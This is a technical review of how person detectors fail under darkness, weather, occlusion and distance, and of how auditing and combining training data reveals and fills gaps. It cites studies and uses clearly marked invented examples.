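The strongest low-light setting leaves 4.5 per cent of the light, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani describe as dim dusk. AP was also close to zero at this setting, so a lower threshold would not have helped. In muddy water, YOLOv11 found 19 per cent of people on SARD but had an AP of 41, which suggests many correct boxes scored just below the threshold.

The low-light result probably overstates the loss with a good camera. The simulation darkens the picture without raising the gain, and Pais and colleagues found that this kind of darkness accounts for much more of the loss than noise does. Vinaykumar and Kamasani do not establish whether low brightness or noise caused the loss. They also ran YOLOv11 on 300 real night images from drones over cities, where it found 2 of 759 people. They had no matching daytime images, so the change of location may explain part of that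 failure. Training on milder simulated darkness raised recall at the darkest simulated level from zero to between 6 and 19 per cent, but YOLOv11 still found only 4 people in the real night images.

Rain and blur had very different effects on HERIDAL and SARD because the simulation scales both effects to the size of the image. At the strongest level, the blur is 100 pixels long on HERIDAL and 16 on SARD, although most people in both collections are of similar size in pixels. A result for blur or rain is therefore hard to interpret unless the size of the people is also given.

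AegisBench also measures box stability by calculating the IoU between a detector's boxes for the same person in the clean and altered images. For YOLOv11 on SARD, this stayed between 0.78 and 0.98, even where recall was close to zero. The measure covers only people found in both images, but it shows that the detector usually missed people entirely rather than misplacing their boxes. An operator could notice a misplaced box but would have no sign that the detector had missed someone. Glare caused a different error, raising Faster R-CNN's false alarms on SARD from 33 to 655.

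### Camera, laser or both

A lidar measures distance with its own laser pulses, so darkness affects it much less than it affects a camera. In *A Comparative Study of 3D Person Detection*, Tamim, Matic-Flierl and Roscher (2026) compared a camera detector (BEVDepth), a lidar detector (PointPillars) and one that combines both sensors (DAL), using recordings from a robot moving indoors and outdoors on a university campus. On the test set, which pools both settings, BEVDepth scored 24.8 AP, PointPillars 58.1 and DAL 73.2.

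A detection counts towards these scores only if its box is in the right place in three dimensions, which is hard for a camera because it does not measure distance. The test also leaves out people with ten or fewer lidar points. Both rules favour the lidar, so the camera's low score does not mean that it missed three-quarters of the people.

The camera's score fell from 58.5 AP within 3 metres to 15.3 beyond 7 metres. The lidar's fell from 72.1 to 47.2, and the combined detector's from 87.7 to 67.0. Heavy occlusion, where objects or other people hide most of the body, reduced the camera's score from 49.0 to 6.2, the lidar's from 69.0 to 21.6 and the combined detector's from 84.1 to 39.0.

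The results for sensor faults were less simple. The table shows AP on the validation set at the strongest level of each simulated fault.

| Fault | Camera | Lidar | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 51.5 | 64.3 |
| Noise in the images | 1.8 | – | 64.2 |
| Fog in the images | 9.1 | – | 64.0 |
| Interference from other lidars | – | 8.1 | 60.9 |
| Part of the lidar's view missing | – | 10.0 | 16.7 |
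| Random lidar errors of about 10 cm | – | 29.4 | 12.8 |
| Lidar data ten frames late | – | – | 20.8 |

With random distance errors, the combined detector did worse than the lidar alone. Bad images had almost no effect on it because it takes the position of each box from the lidar. This helps when the camera fails, but it also means the camera cannot make up for a faulty lidar. The fog test altered only the images, but real fog also scatters laser light.

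### Why combined changes do more harm

Suppose a detector gives someone a score of 0.7 and the threshold for detection is 0.5. Distance and dim light each lower the score by 0.15. With either change alone, the score is 0.55 and the detector still finds the person, but with both, the score drops to 0.4 and the detector misses them. Testing each change separately would not reveal this miss.

The results of Tamim and colleagues fit this pattern. If distance and occlusion acted independently, each would reduce the score by the same proportion whether or not the other was present. For the camera, distance alone leaves 24 per cent of the score and heavy occlusion alone leaves 20 per cent, so the two together should leave about 5 per cent of 67.8 AP, or 3.3 AP. The last column gives this estimate for each detector.

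| Detector | Near, in full view | Far, in full view | Near, heavily hidden | Far, heavily hidden | Estimate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 67.8 | 16.2 | 13.7 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Lidar | 75.3 | 55.7 | 26.4 | 9.7 | 19.5 |
| Combined | 88.9 | 77.7 | 48.2 | 29.6 | 42.1 |

All three did worse than the estimate. This check is rough, because AP is not simply the share of people found and each group contains different people, but it is still a reason to distrust predictions about combined changes that are based on single ones. AegisBench applies its conditions one at a time, so it does not test combinations such as a flood at night.

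### When another sensor helps more

Adding another sensor helps more than adding images when even human annotators cannot find the people in the frames, for instance because leaves cover them or the camera collects too little light.

A thermal camera records body heat and works in complete darkness. Venkat and Anjali describe a drone system by Schedl and colleagues that merges thermal images taken along a flight path, combining what is visible through different gaps in the leaves into a clearer view of the ground. The system found 38 of 42 people hidden under forest canopy, with one false alert. The drone flew slowly at about 35 metres, and the method needs people to stay still and be warmer than their surroundings. In Venkat and Anjali's tests on colour video, the detectors placed a motionless person in earth-coloured clothes among their top 16 candidates in at most 7.5 per cent of samples.

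### Finding the cause at a new site

When a detector fails at a new site, the quickest way to find the cause is to start from a scene where it works and change one factor at a time.

1. **Check the software first.** Run images from the working site through the new site's equipment, with the same image size, compression and threshold. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, installed a vehicle detector on a car with five cameras, where it scored 0.041 out of 1 despite correct calibration. Correcting its built-in assumptions about camera geometry and the time between frames raised this to 0.420 without any retraining.
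2. **Keep the people the same.** Ask the same group, in the same clothes, to walk the same routes at both sites. Otherwise a change of place is also a change of dress.
3. **Change one factor, then change it back.** A portable mast changes the height and a dimmer changes the light. To separate angle from size, zoom in until people are as tall in pixels as before.
4. **Work backwards from the failing scene.** Restore one factor at a time, which reveals combinations that the third step misses.

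Suppose a detector works in a warehouse and fails in a loading yard, where the camera is higher and the light is dim. The miss rates in this example are invented.

| Place | Camera height | Light | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 2.5 m | Bright | 4% |
| Yard | 2.5 m | Bright | 6% |
| Warehouse | 6 m | Bright | 10% |
| Warehouse | 2.5 m | Dim | 9% |
| Yard | 6 m | Dim | 45% |
| Warehouse | 6 m | Dim | 38% |
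| Yard | 2.5 m | Dim | 12% |
| Yard | 6 m | Bright | 13% |

Made separately, the three changes add 2, 6 and 5 percentage points to the miss rate. Adding these together would give a rate of 17 per cent in the yard, but the actual rate is 45 per cent. Undoing one change at a time shows why. Restoring the warehouse background barely helps, but lowering the camera or brightening the light removes most of the misses. The cause is the combination of height and dim light, so either a lower mount or a lamp would prevent most of the misses. If neither is possible, the new training images should show people from above in dim light, because pictures from above by day and from low down in the dark might not be enough.

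Weather is harder to control, so the operator can leave the camera running for a few weeks and compare wet and dry days at the same hour and threshold, counting both false alarms and misses.

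## Listing the conditions of use and checking the training data against them

Many detector failures come from conditions, or combinations of conditions, that the training images lack. A coverage audit can find these gaps before they cause failures at a new site. The operator lists the conditions in which the detector will be used and counts how often each occurs in the training data. This requires the images and their labels, but not the detector.

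### From the site to a table of counts

The audit starts by stating where the detector will work, at what hours and for whom. Engineers of automated vehicles call this the operational design domain. In a hypothetical goods yard, open day and night, workers and forklifts share the ground. A camera on the wall counts people, and another on a forklift stops the vehicle when someone is in the way.

The operator then lists the factors that vary there and may affect detection, such as face covering, clothing, age, posture, light, camera, site and weather. The list also includes people's height in pixels, because people who appear small in the image are hard to detect in almost any conditions.

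*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist for damage to the image itself. It sorts faults into twelve groups by origin (the environment, the sensor and lens, the camera's processing, or transmission) and by visible effect, such as noise, blur or wrong exposure. The origin matters because poor focus, movement and heavy smoothing blur a picture in different ways, and a detector that copes with one may fail on another.

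Each factor needs a few levels, defined clearly enough that two people would apply them the same way. Measured quantities work best, such as lux at ground level for light. The severity numbers in corruption benchmarks are a poor choice. Becker and colleagues measured how much standard corruptions change COCO images and found that level 3 could be barely measurable in one implementation and severe in another. By one of their measures, level 3 of the colour-saturation corruption changed the images less than level 1 did.

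The yard example has four factors: face covering (none, surgical mask or balaclava), light (bright, dim or dark), camera (wall or forklift) and posture (standing or kneeling). These give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 full combinations and 37 pairs of levels, with 9 pairs for face covering and light, 4 for camera and posture, and 6 for each of the other four pairings. As factors are added, the number of full combinations grows much faster than the number of pairs. Eight factors with three levels each give 6,561 full combinations but only 252 pairs, so a large audit usually has to check pairs and keep full combinations for the most dangerous cases.

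The next step is to label face covering and posture for each person rather than each picture, because two people in one picture can differ. For *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), two annotators independently labelled the age and gender of pedestrians, and an arbitrator helped to settle disagreements. Labelling is affordable on a moderate scale. For *Wake Vision*, Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024) paid workers $7,000 to relabel about 70,000 images, or ten cents each.

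For a very large collection, it may only be practical to check a random sample. If a combination never occurs among 3,000 randomly chosen people, its true share is probably below 0.1 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 divided by the sample size). A collection of a million people could still contain up to 1,000 examples of it.

Suppose the training data for the yard contain 10,000 people, with these invented counts:

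| | Bright | Dim | Dark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No covering | 4,240 | 1,300 | 1,960 | 7,500 |
| Surgical mask | 1,700 | 300 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Balaclava | 340 | 120 | 40 | 500 |
| Total | 6,280 | 1,720 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Masked people make up 20 per cent of the data, and so do people in the dark, but nobody in the data is both masked and in the dark. If masks and darkness were unrelated, there would be about 400 such people. A report that listed each factor separately would not show this gap. It can easily arise, for instance if all the night pictures date from before the yard required masks.

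### Which gaps to fill first

Few operators can fill every gap, so the last step is to rank the gaps. A reasonable score multiplies how often a combination of conditions occurs in use by its miss rate and by the severity of a miss. The frequency has to come from recordings at the site. The miss rate can come from a small test with staff, like the paired test described for masks. In this invented example, a miss by the forklift camera is ten times as severe as a miss by the wall camera, because it can lead to an injury.

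| Missing combination | People per 10,000 at the yard | Miss rate in a small test | Cost of a miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, dark, wall camera | 300 | 15% | 1 | 45 |
| Mask, dark, forklift camera | 100 | 15% | 10 | 150 |
| Balaclava, dark, kneeling, forklift camera | 10 | 60% | 10 | 60 |

The rarest combination ranks above the most common one, but the order can depend on how bad the operator judges each miss to be. If a miss by the forklift camera were only five times as bad, the scores would be 45, 75 and 30, and the balaclava would drop to last place. The operator can then work down the list, filling gaps with new photographs, other datasets or synthetic images.

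### What a coverage score leaves out

Combinatorial coverage, a measure from software testing, sums up such a table in one number. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives the definition for a dataset *D* as

CCₜ(*D*) = |*D*ₜ| / |*U*ₜ|,

where *U*ₜ is the set of all valid combinations of *t* levels and *D*ₜ is the set of those that occur in *D*. Suppose that the 40 people in balaclavas in the dark are all standing in view of the wall camera, and that the data contain every other combination except masks in the dark. The yard's coverage is then:

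| Levels combined (*t*) | Possible | Present | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 37 | 36 | 97% |
| 3 | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| 4 | 36 | 29 | 81% |

The same data score anywhere from 81 to 100 per cent, so a coverage figure means little without its *t*.

Some possible combinations never occur in use. Lanus, Freeman, Kuhn and Kacker therefore developed a second measure, set difference combinatorial coverage, which compares the training data *S* with a set *T*, for example recordings from the site:

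SDCCₜ(*T*, *S*) = |*T*ₜ \ *S*ₜ| / |*T*ₜ|.

This is the share of the combinations in *T* that are missing from *S*, so 0 is the best result. If a week of recordings from the yard contains 30 of the 37 pairs, and only masks in the dark is missing from *S*, the result is 1/30, or 3 per cent. It would still be 3 per cent if half the people at the yard wore masks in the dark, because the measure counts combinations, not people.

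*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) reports that Lanus and colleagues found that a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model. A high coverage score still guarantees very little, because one example is enough for a combination to count as present. Nine well-chosen photographs could contain all 37 pairs in the yard example, but nine are too few to train a detector. Requiring a minimum count for each pair helps, but the pictures may still be near-copies. The 40 people in balaclavas could be 40 video frames of one guard, so the operator should also count the different people, places and days in each cell.

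Counts also depend on correct labels. Banbury and colleagues estimate that 15.2 per cent of the labels in their larger training set were wrong, and 6.8 per cent in a smaller, cleaner one. Such errors matter most in small cells. If annotators wrongly recorded a mask on 1 per cent of the 1,960 bare-faced people in the dark, the empty cell for masked people in the dark would appear to hold about 20 people. Rechecking a sample gives an estimate of the error rate. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), experts rechecked 200 random images from a corrected dataset and found that 2 of 379 pedestrians still had no box.

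A coverage score also cannot reveal a factor that nobody listed, such as umbrellas or wet ground.

### SMIRK: conditions of use as data requirements

SMIRK is an experimental emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a full safety case for its detector, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They kept that use narrow: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a car travelling at up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. They then turned these conditions into written requirements for the data, under four headings:

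- **Relevant:** the images show roads and people that match the stated conditions, from the position of the car's own camera.
- **Complete:** people appear at distances from 10 to 100 metres, from all angles, at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h, and sometimes partly hidden.
- **Balanced:** the data represent gender and age groups fairly, and include images without pedestrians.
- **Accurate:** every pedestrian has a box that contains the whole body and is at most 10 per cent too large in any dimension.

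A matrix links each safety requirement to the data requirements that support it, so a developer who changes one requirement can see which others to check.

A script then generated 616 scenarios for each of eight simulated people. One of the eight is a child, so children make up 12.5 per cent of the dataset, close to the 12 per cent of deadly pedestrian accidents in Sweden that involve people under 20. But Borg and colleagues deliberately put each simulated person in only one part of the data, and the child went into the final test set. The detector therefore trained on three adults and no children. An audit of the whole dataset would not reveal this, so the operator has to count the people in the training set separately.

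The final test also included two adults who were new to the detector, SMIRK. Over all distances, SMIRK missed 0.1 per cent of the images of these adults and 6.1 per cent of the images of the child. It missed the child in 0.6 per cent of images within 80 metres, the range that the performance requirements cover, and in 24 per cent of images beyond that. Borg and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the small number of pixels the child takes up at long range. The lack of children in the training data may also have contributed, since a child 100 metres away was probably smaller in the picture than any adult the detector had trained on. The simulated scenery hardly varied apart from moving clouds, so these rates are weak evidence of how SMIRK would perform on real streets.

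For the system tests, Borg and colleagues reduced 2,430 combinations of six factors to 25 scenarios. These cannot cover every pair of levels, as they say the scenarios do, because the six appearances and five walking directions make 30 pairs, all physically possible, and each scenario can contain only one of them. In the published list, only one person walks straight towards the car. A quick way to check such claims is to multiply the numbers of levels in the two largest factors, which gives the minimum number of tests.

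### Wake Vision: test scores by light, distance and group

Wake Vision contains almost six million photographs for training networks small enough to run on very cheap chips. These networks only classify pictures by whether they contain a person and don't draw boxes around people, so their scores don't apply to person detectors. The way Banbury and colleagues divide the test set is still useful for an audit.

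They classify lighting by a picture's average brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, where below 85 is dark and above 170 is bright. They classify distance by the share of the picture that the person's box fills, where over 60 per cent is near and under 10 per cent is far. Perceived gender and age come from annotators' labels. The brightness rule is crude because a camera that raises its gain at night can produce a noisy picture of normal brightness, and someone in a dark doorway may appear in a bright picture. For a person detector, it would be better to measure brightness inside each person's box and also record the time of day.

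The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. Models trained on Wake Vision scored 0.91 on near people and 0.59 on far ones. Models trained on Visual Wake Words, an older and much smaller collection, did worse on most subsets but scored 0.67 on far people. The likely reason is that Banbury and colleagues excluded people who filled less than 5 per cent of the picture when building Wake Vision's cleaner training set, while the limit in the older collection was 0.5 per cent. They also tried the lower limit, but it reduced performance in other settings by too much. Filling a gap in the training data can therefore make a detector worse elsewhere, at least if its network is very small.

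Being rare in the data did not by itself give a group a low score. Older people appear in only 276 of the test pictures and the middle age group in 6,595, and the training pictures come from the same source. Yet the models scored 0.94 on older people and 0.91 on the middle group. The lowest age score, 0.71, was for people whose age the annotators could not tell, probably because whatever hid their age also made them hard to detect. An audit should keep these people in a level called "unknown", because dropping them removes many of the hardest cases.

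### Does scarcity explain the missed children?

In street images, the clearest difference in detection between groups is by age. Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of images, counting only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. On average, the detectors missed 43.9 per cent of children and 23.8 per cent of adults. The gap also appeared in more accurate detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which missed 26 per cent of children and 5 per cent of adults. At night the average for children rose to 63 per cent, although this figure is based on only about 70 children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found clearly worse results for children. Li and colleagues also found that the detectors missed a slightly higher percentage of women than men at night (36.6 against 33.2 per cent), with no such difference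 by day.

An obvious explanation is that the training data contain too few children. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) partly supports this, noting that traditional datasets often fail to represent young pedestrians across different conditions. These datasets lack age labels, so a developer cannot simply count the children in them. Children make up 3 per cent of the people whose age Li and colleagues labelled, but those people appear in test images, not training images.

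Li and colleagues favour a different explanation, which is that children are small. They found that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small boxes. This is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out scarcity, because they did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels. *ICON²* (2023) proposes a general method for measuring gaps between groups more reliably. A simple version sorts everyone by height in the picture, as in this invented example:

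| Height in the picture | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50–99 pixels | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 66 of 200 (33%) |
| 100–199 pixels | 360 of 3,000 (12%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |
| 200 pixels or more | 240 of 6,000 (4%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| All | 900 of 10,000 (9%) | 85 of 400 (21%) |

The overall gap is 12 percentage points, but at equal height it is at most 3. Size would explain most of the gap here, and a camera with more pixels, or more training images of small people of any age, would help more than pictures of children close to the camera. If the gap remained at equal height, a scarcity of children in the training data would become a more likely cause, though children also differ from adults in their proportions and movements. The developer could test this with a retraining experiment like the one described for reflective clothing, adding pictures of children to one copy of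 the training data and the same number of pictures of equally small adults to another.

The evidence on skin colour is contradictory. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) labelled the skin colour of pedestrians in BDD100K, a collection of US driving images, and trained several detectors on it. AP was between 4 and 10 per cent lower for darker-skinned people, and neither the time of day nor occlusion explained the gap. The training images had about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people, so the scarcity of darker-skinned people is a plausible cause. However, the researchers had only 100 darker-skinned people large enough to label in the validation images. They calculate that confirming a gap of 0.05 in AP would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. They did see the same pattern in the larger training set and across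 many training runs.

Li and colleagues used skin-colour labels for 3,513 people from the same collection and found almost no average gap, with miss rates of 30.2 per cent for lighter-skinned and 29.7 per cent for darker-skinned people. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points. The two studies' results may differ partly because AP, unlike the miss rate, also depends on false alarms. Neither study covers distant pedestrians, because annotators could not judge their skin colour reliably. The 3.5 to 1 imbalance is a good reason to test a detector for a gap, but does not show that the detector has one.

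### Searching for gaps automatically

A hand-made table contains only the factors that someone thought of. To find others, the operator can use a network that summarises each picture as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar pictures have similar embeddings, so the operator can look for pictures from the site that have no close match in the training data. This requires no labels and might reveal, for example, that the training data lack umbrellas. But the software does not name the groups of pictures it finds, and the result depends on what the network has learned to treat as similar. If the embeddings mostly reflect the background, a masked worker will match a bare-faced one in the same yard, and the operator will not notice that the training data lack masks.

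Vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, can describe a group in words. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose conditions under which a detector might fail, and a vision-language model to check each proposal against specific image regions. Repairing models using the groups found this way improved their detection considerably. The method does not depend on unnamed clusters or a fixed list of attributes, but it does need images to check the proposals against. Until someone photographed masked people in the dark, it could not confirm that the yard's detector misses them.

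The same models can also do the labelling. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 232 road conditions without training them for the task. The best method gave the model definitions, asked it to reason step by step and split the list among several specialised prompts. Newer models may well do better. The main test used ten images per condition, mostly taken by day, and left out pedestrians, so it is weak evidence of how well a model would recognise a mask at night. The scoring counted only whether the model named the main condition in each picture, and did not penalise extra, wrong labels.

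In an audit, wrong labels can do more harm than missing ones, because they make an empty cell look filled. The hand-made table is still necessary because it lists combinations that have no pictures. Software can fill in most of the labels and suggest new factors, but a person should check the rare cells. In the yard example, that means looking at everyone the software labels as masked and in the dark, which takes a few minutes if there are only 20.

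## Choosing and combining varied training sets

Once an audit has found gaps in the training data, an operator can photograph the missing conditions or add images that someone else has already labelled. Existing images are much cheaper, and some public collections show hundreds of thousands of people. But these images come from other places and cameras and follow other labelling rules, so adding them can improve the detector a lot, have no effect or make it worse.

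### Between Los Angeles and Germany

The 2020 study by Hasan and colleagues compared two collections filmed from cars. Caltech has 42,782 images from Los Angeles but only 1,273 different people, while CityPersons has about 19,000 different people in 2,975 training images. The table shows log-average miss rates in per cent for people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible.

| Detector | CityPersons, tested on CityPersons | CityPersons, tested on Caltech | Caltech, tested on Caltech | Caltech, tested on CityPersons |
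|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, adapted for pedestrians | 15.4 | 21.1 | 8.7 | 46.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, plain | 24.1 | 17.6 | 12.2 | 52.4 |
| ALFNet | 12.0 | 17.8 | 6.1 | 47.3 |
| CSP | 11.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 43.7 |
| PRNet | 10.8 | 10.7 | – | – |
| BGCNet | 8.8 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 41.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, plain, newer backbone | 16.4 | 11.8 | 9.7 | 40.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 11.2 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 36.5 |

The two middle columns use the same test images, so the difference between them comes from the training data. Error more than doubled for four specialised designs, the adapted Faster R-CNN, ALFNet, CSP and BGCNet. Cascade R-CNN's error rose from 6.2 to 8.8, which Hasan and colleagues call comparable, although it is a 42 per cent increase. Every detector does badly in the last column, so a general design did not make up for training on images of so few people in one city.

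Hasan and colleagues blame design choices that suit one dataset, such as candidate box sizes matched to the heights of the people in it. The two Faster R-CNNs with the older backbone may not be a fair test of this, although the adaptations helped on CityPersons and hurt on Caltech. The adapted version's scores of 21.1 and 46.9 closely match the 21.18 and 46.91 that Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) reported for the same design in *CityPersons*. Zhang and colleagues appear to have scored Caltech against its original, less accurate annotations, while Hasan and colleagues used corrected ones. BGCNet and Cascade R-CNN are better to compare because they share a backbone. BGCNet did better whenever training and test images came from the same collection, and Cascade R-CNN whenever they did not.

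### What broad data added

Hasan and colleagues then trained Cascade R-CNN on much more varied images. CrowdHuman has 15,000 pictures from the web with about 23 people in each, Wider Pedestrian has 90,000 pictures from surveillance cameras and streets, and EuroCity Persons has driving images from 12 European countries. In the table, "then" means that the detector was trained on one collection and then trained further (fine-tuned) on the next. Each cell gives the log-average miss rates for mostly visible people, small people (50 to 75 pixels tall) and heavily hidden people.

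| Training data | Tested on CityPersons | Tested on Caltech |
|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | 11.2 / 14.0 / 37.1 | 8.8 / 9.8 / 28.8 |
| Caltech | 36.5 / – / – | 6.2 / 7.4 / 55.3 |
| EuroCity Persons | 10.9 / 11.4 / 40.9 | 8.1 / 9.6 / 29.9 |
| CrowdHuman | 15.1 / 21.4 / 49.8 | 3.4 / 11.2 / 32.3 |
| Wider Pedestrian | 16.0 / 21.6 / 57.4 | 3.2 / 10.8 / 31.7 |
| CrowdHuman and Wider Pedestrian | 12.8 / – / – | – |
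| All three merged | 10.9 / 12.7 / 43.1 | – |
| CrowdHuman, then EuroCity Persons | 10.3 / 12.6 / 40.7 | 2.9 / 11.4 / 30.8 |
| Wider Pedestrian, then EuroCity Persons | 9.7 / 11.8 / 37.7 | 2.5 / 9.9 / 31.0 |
| Both, then EuroCity Persons | 9.7 / 12.1 / 39.8 | – |

When trained on CrowdHuman and Wider Pedestrian together, the detector had an error of 12.8 per cent on CityPersons, compared with 11.2 per cent when trained on CityPersons' own images. That is a good result without any CityPersons training images, but the combined training images contained 33 times as many people, and some of the Wider Pedestrian images also come from streets. On Caltech, training on either collection alone gave roughly half the error of training on Caltech itself.

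The order of training also mattered, and the best results came from starting with broad data and finishing with EuroCity Persons, the collection most like the test images. Merging all three collections gave an error of 10.9 per cent on CityPersons, the same as EuroCity Persons alone, so the 105,000 extra images did not help. Using those extra images as a first stage lowered the error to 9.7 per cent. Merging may have been less effective because only 17 per cent of the merged images came from EuroCity Persons, so most of the training was on other kinds of picture. Hasan and colleagues did not try a merged set that drew EuroCity images more often, which might have worked as well as the two stages.

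Small networks gained most from training on an additional dataset. Cascade R-CNN with MobileNet, a backbone for phones and other small devices, scored 19.1 per cent on CityPersons (lower is better) after training on EuroCity Persons alone, and 11.4 per cent when it trained on Wider Pedestrian first. Training on CityPersons itself gave 12.0 per cent.

Broad training data remained useful even when images from the target setting were available. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrian Detection*, added CityPersons as a third training stage after Wider Pedestrian and EuroCity Persons. Cascade R-CNN's error fell to 7.5 per cent, and to 28.0 per cent for heavily hidden people.

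The same study replaced Cascade R-CNN's usual backbone, a convolutional network called HRNet, with Swin, a transformer. Swin did better when both training and test images came from European streets, for instance 4.5 against 6.9 per cent within EuroCity Persons. When trained on CrowdHuman or Wider Pedestrian alone, it did worse in five of six tests, for instance 10.1 against 3.4 per cent when trained on CrowdHuman and tested on Caltech. Hasan and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks cope better with large shifts, but suggested that transformers might only have needed better training settings. The comparison covers only one network of each kind, both from 2021 or earlier, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

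### More images, more people, more scenes or better labels?

Zhang and colleagues trained the same Faster R-CNN on CityPersons and on two older driving collections, Caltech and KITTI, then tested each version on six collections. The average log-average miss rate was 21.0 per cent with CityPersons, 30.0 with Caltech and 38.0 with KITTI, which comes from one German city. On KITTI's own images, the CityPersons version had a miss rate of 8.7 per cent, almost as good as the 8.4 per cent of the version trained on KITTI. The comparison cannot separate the effects of variety from those of image size and label quality, because CityPersons has more cities, seasons and different people than the other two, as well as larger images and more careful labels.

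Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2019), in *EuroCity Persons*, came closer by changing one thing at a time within their own collection.

Larger random training samples from all 31 cities added images and people while keeping the scenes roughly the same. Faster R-CNN's log-average miss rate was 10.0 per cent with 75 per cent of the images and 9.4 per cent with all of them. The error fell by a similar amount each time the data doubled, and was projected to reach about 7.6 per cent if the number of pedestrians rose from 110,000 to 220,000. If the pattern held, the next equal improvement would need another 220,000 pedestrians.

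To test the effect of region, Braun and colleagues built two sets of 15,000 pedestrians, one from western and one from eastern central Europe, with similar seasons, weather, times of day and crowding. They repeated the test on 20 different splits. To test the effect of lighting, they cut the larger daytime set to the size of the night set.

| Training images | West | East | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
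| Same region or light as the test | 12.8 | 9.2 | 14.5 | 18.6 |
| The other region or light | 14.5 | 11.2 | 21.3 | 33.4 |
| Both | 12.4 | 9.8 | 14.6 | 23.1 |

Training in the other region raised the error by about 2 points, which was statistically significant, but changing the light raised it far more. The mixed day and night set removed about 70 per cent of the night-time increase, with almost no increase in daytime error. This set was no larger than the others, so its gain at night came from variety rather than size. A detector that has never trained on night images would clearly benefit more from adding some than from adding more daylight images.

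**Better labels.** Zhang and colleagues kept the CityPersons images and changed only the annotations. With boxes around only the visible part of each person, the error was 22.5 per cent. It fell to 21.3 per cent when they also marked ignore regions, which training should skip because an annotator could not tell whether or how many people were present. Boxes around the full body, including hidden parts, brought it to 15.1 per cent. The test also used full-body boxes, so part of this gain comes from training and testing under the same rule. In practice, this consistency matters as much as accuracy.

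Braun and colleagues deliberately damaged good labels. Deleting a quarter of the boxes raised the error from 9.4 to 11.7 per cent, whereas leaving out a quarter of the images raised it only to 10.0. Deleting boxes does more harm because the unlabelled people are still in the pictures, and training treats them as background. Adding false boxes in random places hardly mattered, even with one false box for every two real ones. But when the false boxes were placed on things that an early detector had mistaken for people, one for every ten real boxes was enough to raise the error to 12.7 per cent.

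None of these experiments isolates the effect of including more distinct people in the training set. Caltech shows each person in about 11 labelled boxes on average and generalises badly. This repetition may be part of the reason, but Caltech also covers only one city. An operator could test this by training one detector on 2,000 people photographed once each and another on 200 people photographed ten times each, at the same sites and in the same light.

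All of these collections predate the pandemic, so they probably contain few surgical masks. Their variety can make a detector better at finding bodies in general, but the detector would still need pictures of masked people in the dark at the goods yard.

### Do large pretrained detectors remove the gap?

Broad pretraining has grown much larger since these studies. Open-vocabulary detectors learn from large collections of images with boxes, captions or both, and can then look for whatever a user types, such as "person". They do very well on everyday photographs. *VL-DINO* (2026) reports 48.5 and 50.0 AP on COCO for its two versions, without training on COCO. These scores are within the range of the YOLO26 family, which was trained on it. Such comparisons need some care, because some models with strong "zero-shot" scores had COCO in their pretraining data, according to *Enhancing Open-Vocabulary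 Object Detection through Multi-Level Fine-Grained Visual-Language Alignment* (2026), which reports 45.8 AP for its own model.

Bad weather and darkness still greatly reduce detection accuracy. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several open-vocabulary detectors on driving images, before and after fine-tuning them on clear daytime images only. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5, averaged over people, riders and five kinds of vehicle. UFR is a conventional detector designed to handle new conditions.

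| Detector | Clear day | Clear night | Rain at dusk | Rain at night | Fog by day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, untouched | 38.9 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 13.8 | 30.2 |
| Grounding DINO, fine-tuned | 70.8 | 56.6 | 52.1 | 32.1 | 48.8 |
| OV-DINO, untouched | 29.2 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 9.6 | 26.0 |
| OV-DINO, fine-tuned | 30.4 | 22.6 | 21.4 | 10.6 | 25.2 |
| UFR | 58.6 | 40.8 | 33.2 | 19.2 | 39.6 |

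Despite its broad pretraining, Grounding DINO without fine-tuning kept only 35 per cent of its clear-day score in rain at night. Fine-tuning on clear days raised its score in every condition. The fine-tuned model also kept a larger share of its clear-day score at night and in rain, but a smaller share in fog. Part of the improvement probably has nothing to do with weather. These datasets label someone on a bicycle as a "rider", not a "person". A model without fine-tuning would not be expected to follow this rule, and fine-tuning teaches it the rule for all five conditions.

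Narrow fine-tuning did harm accuracy when the new images looked very different from the training images. Fine-tuning on photographs lowered Grounding DINO's score on comic-book drawings of people, animals and vehicles from 57.7 to 51.8, and lowered the score of GLIP, an older model, from 34.8 to 16.1.

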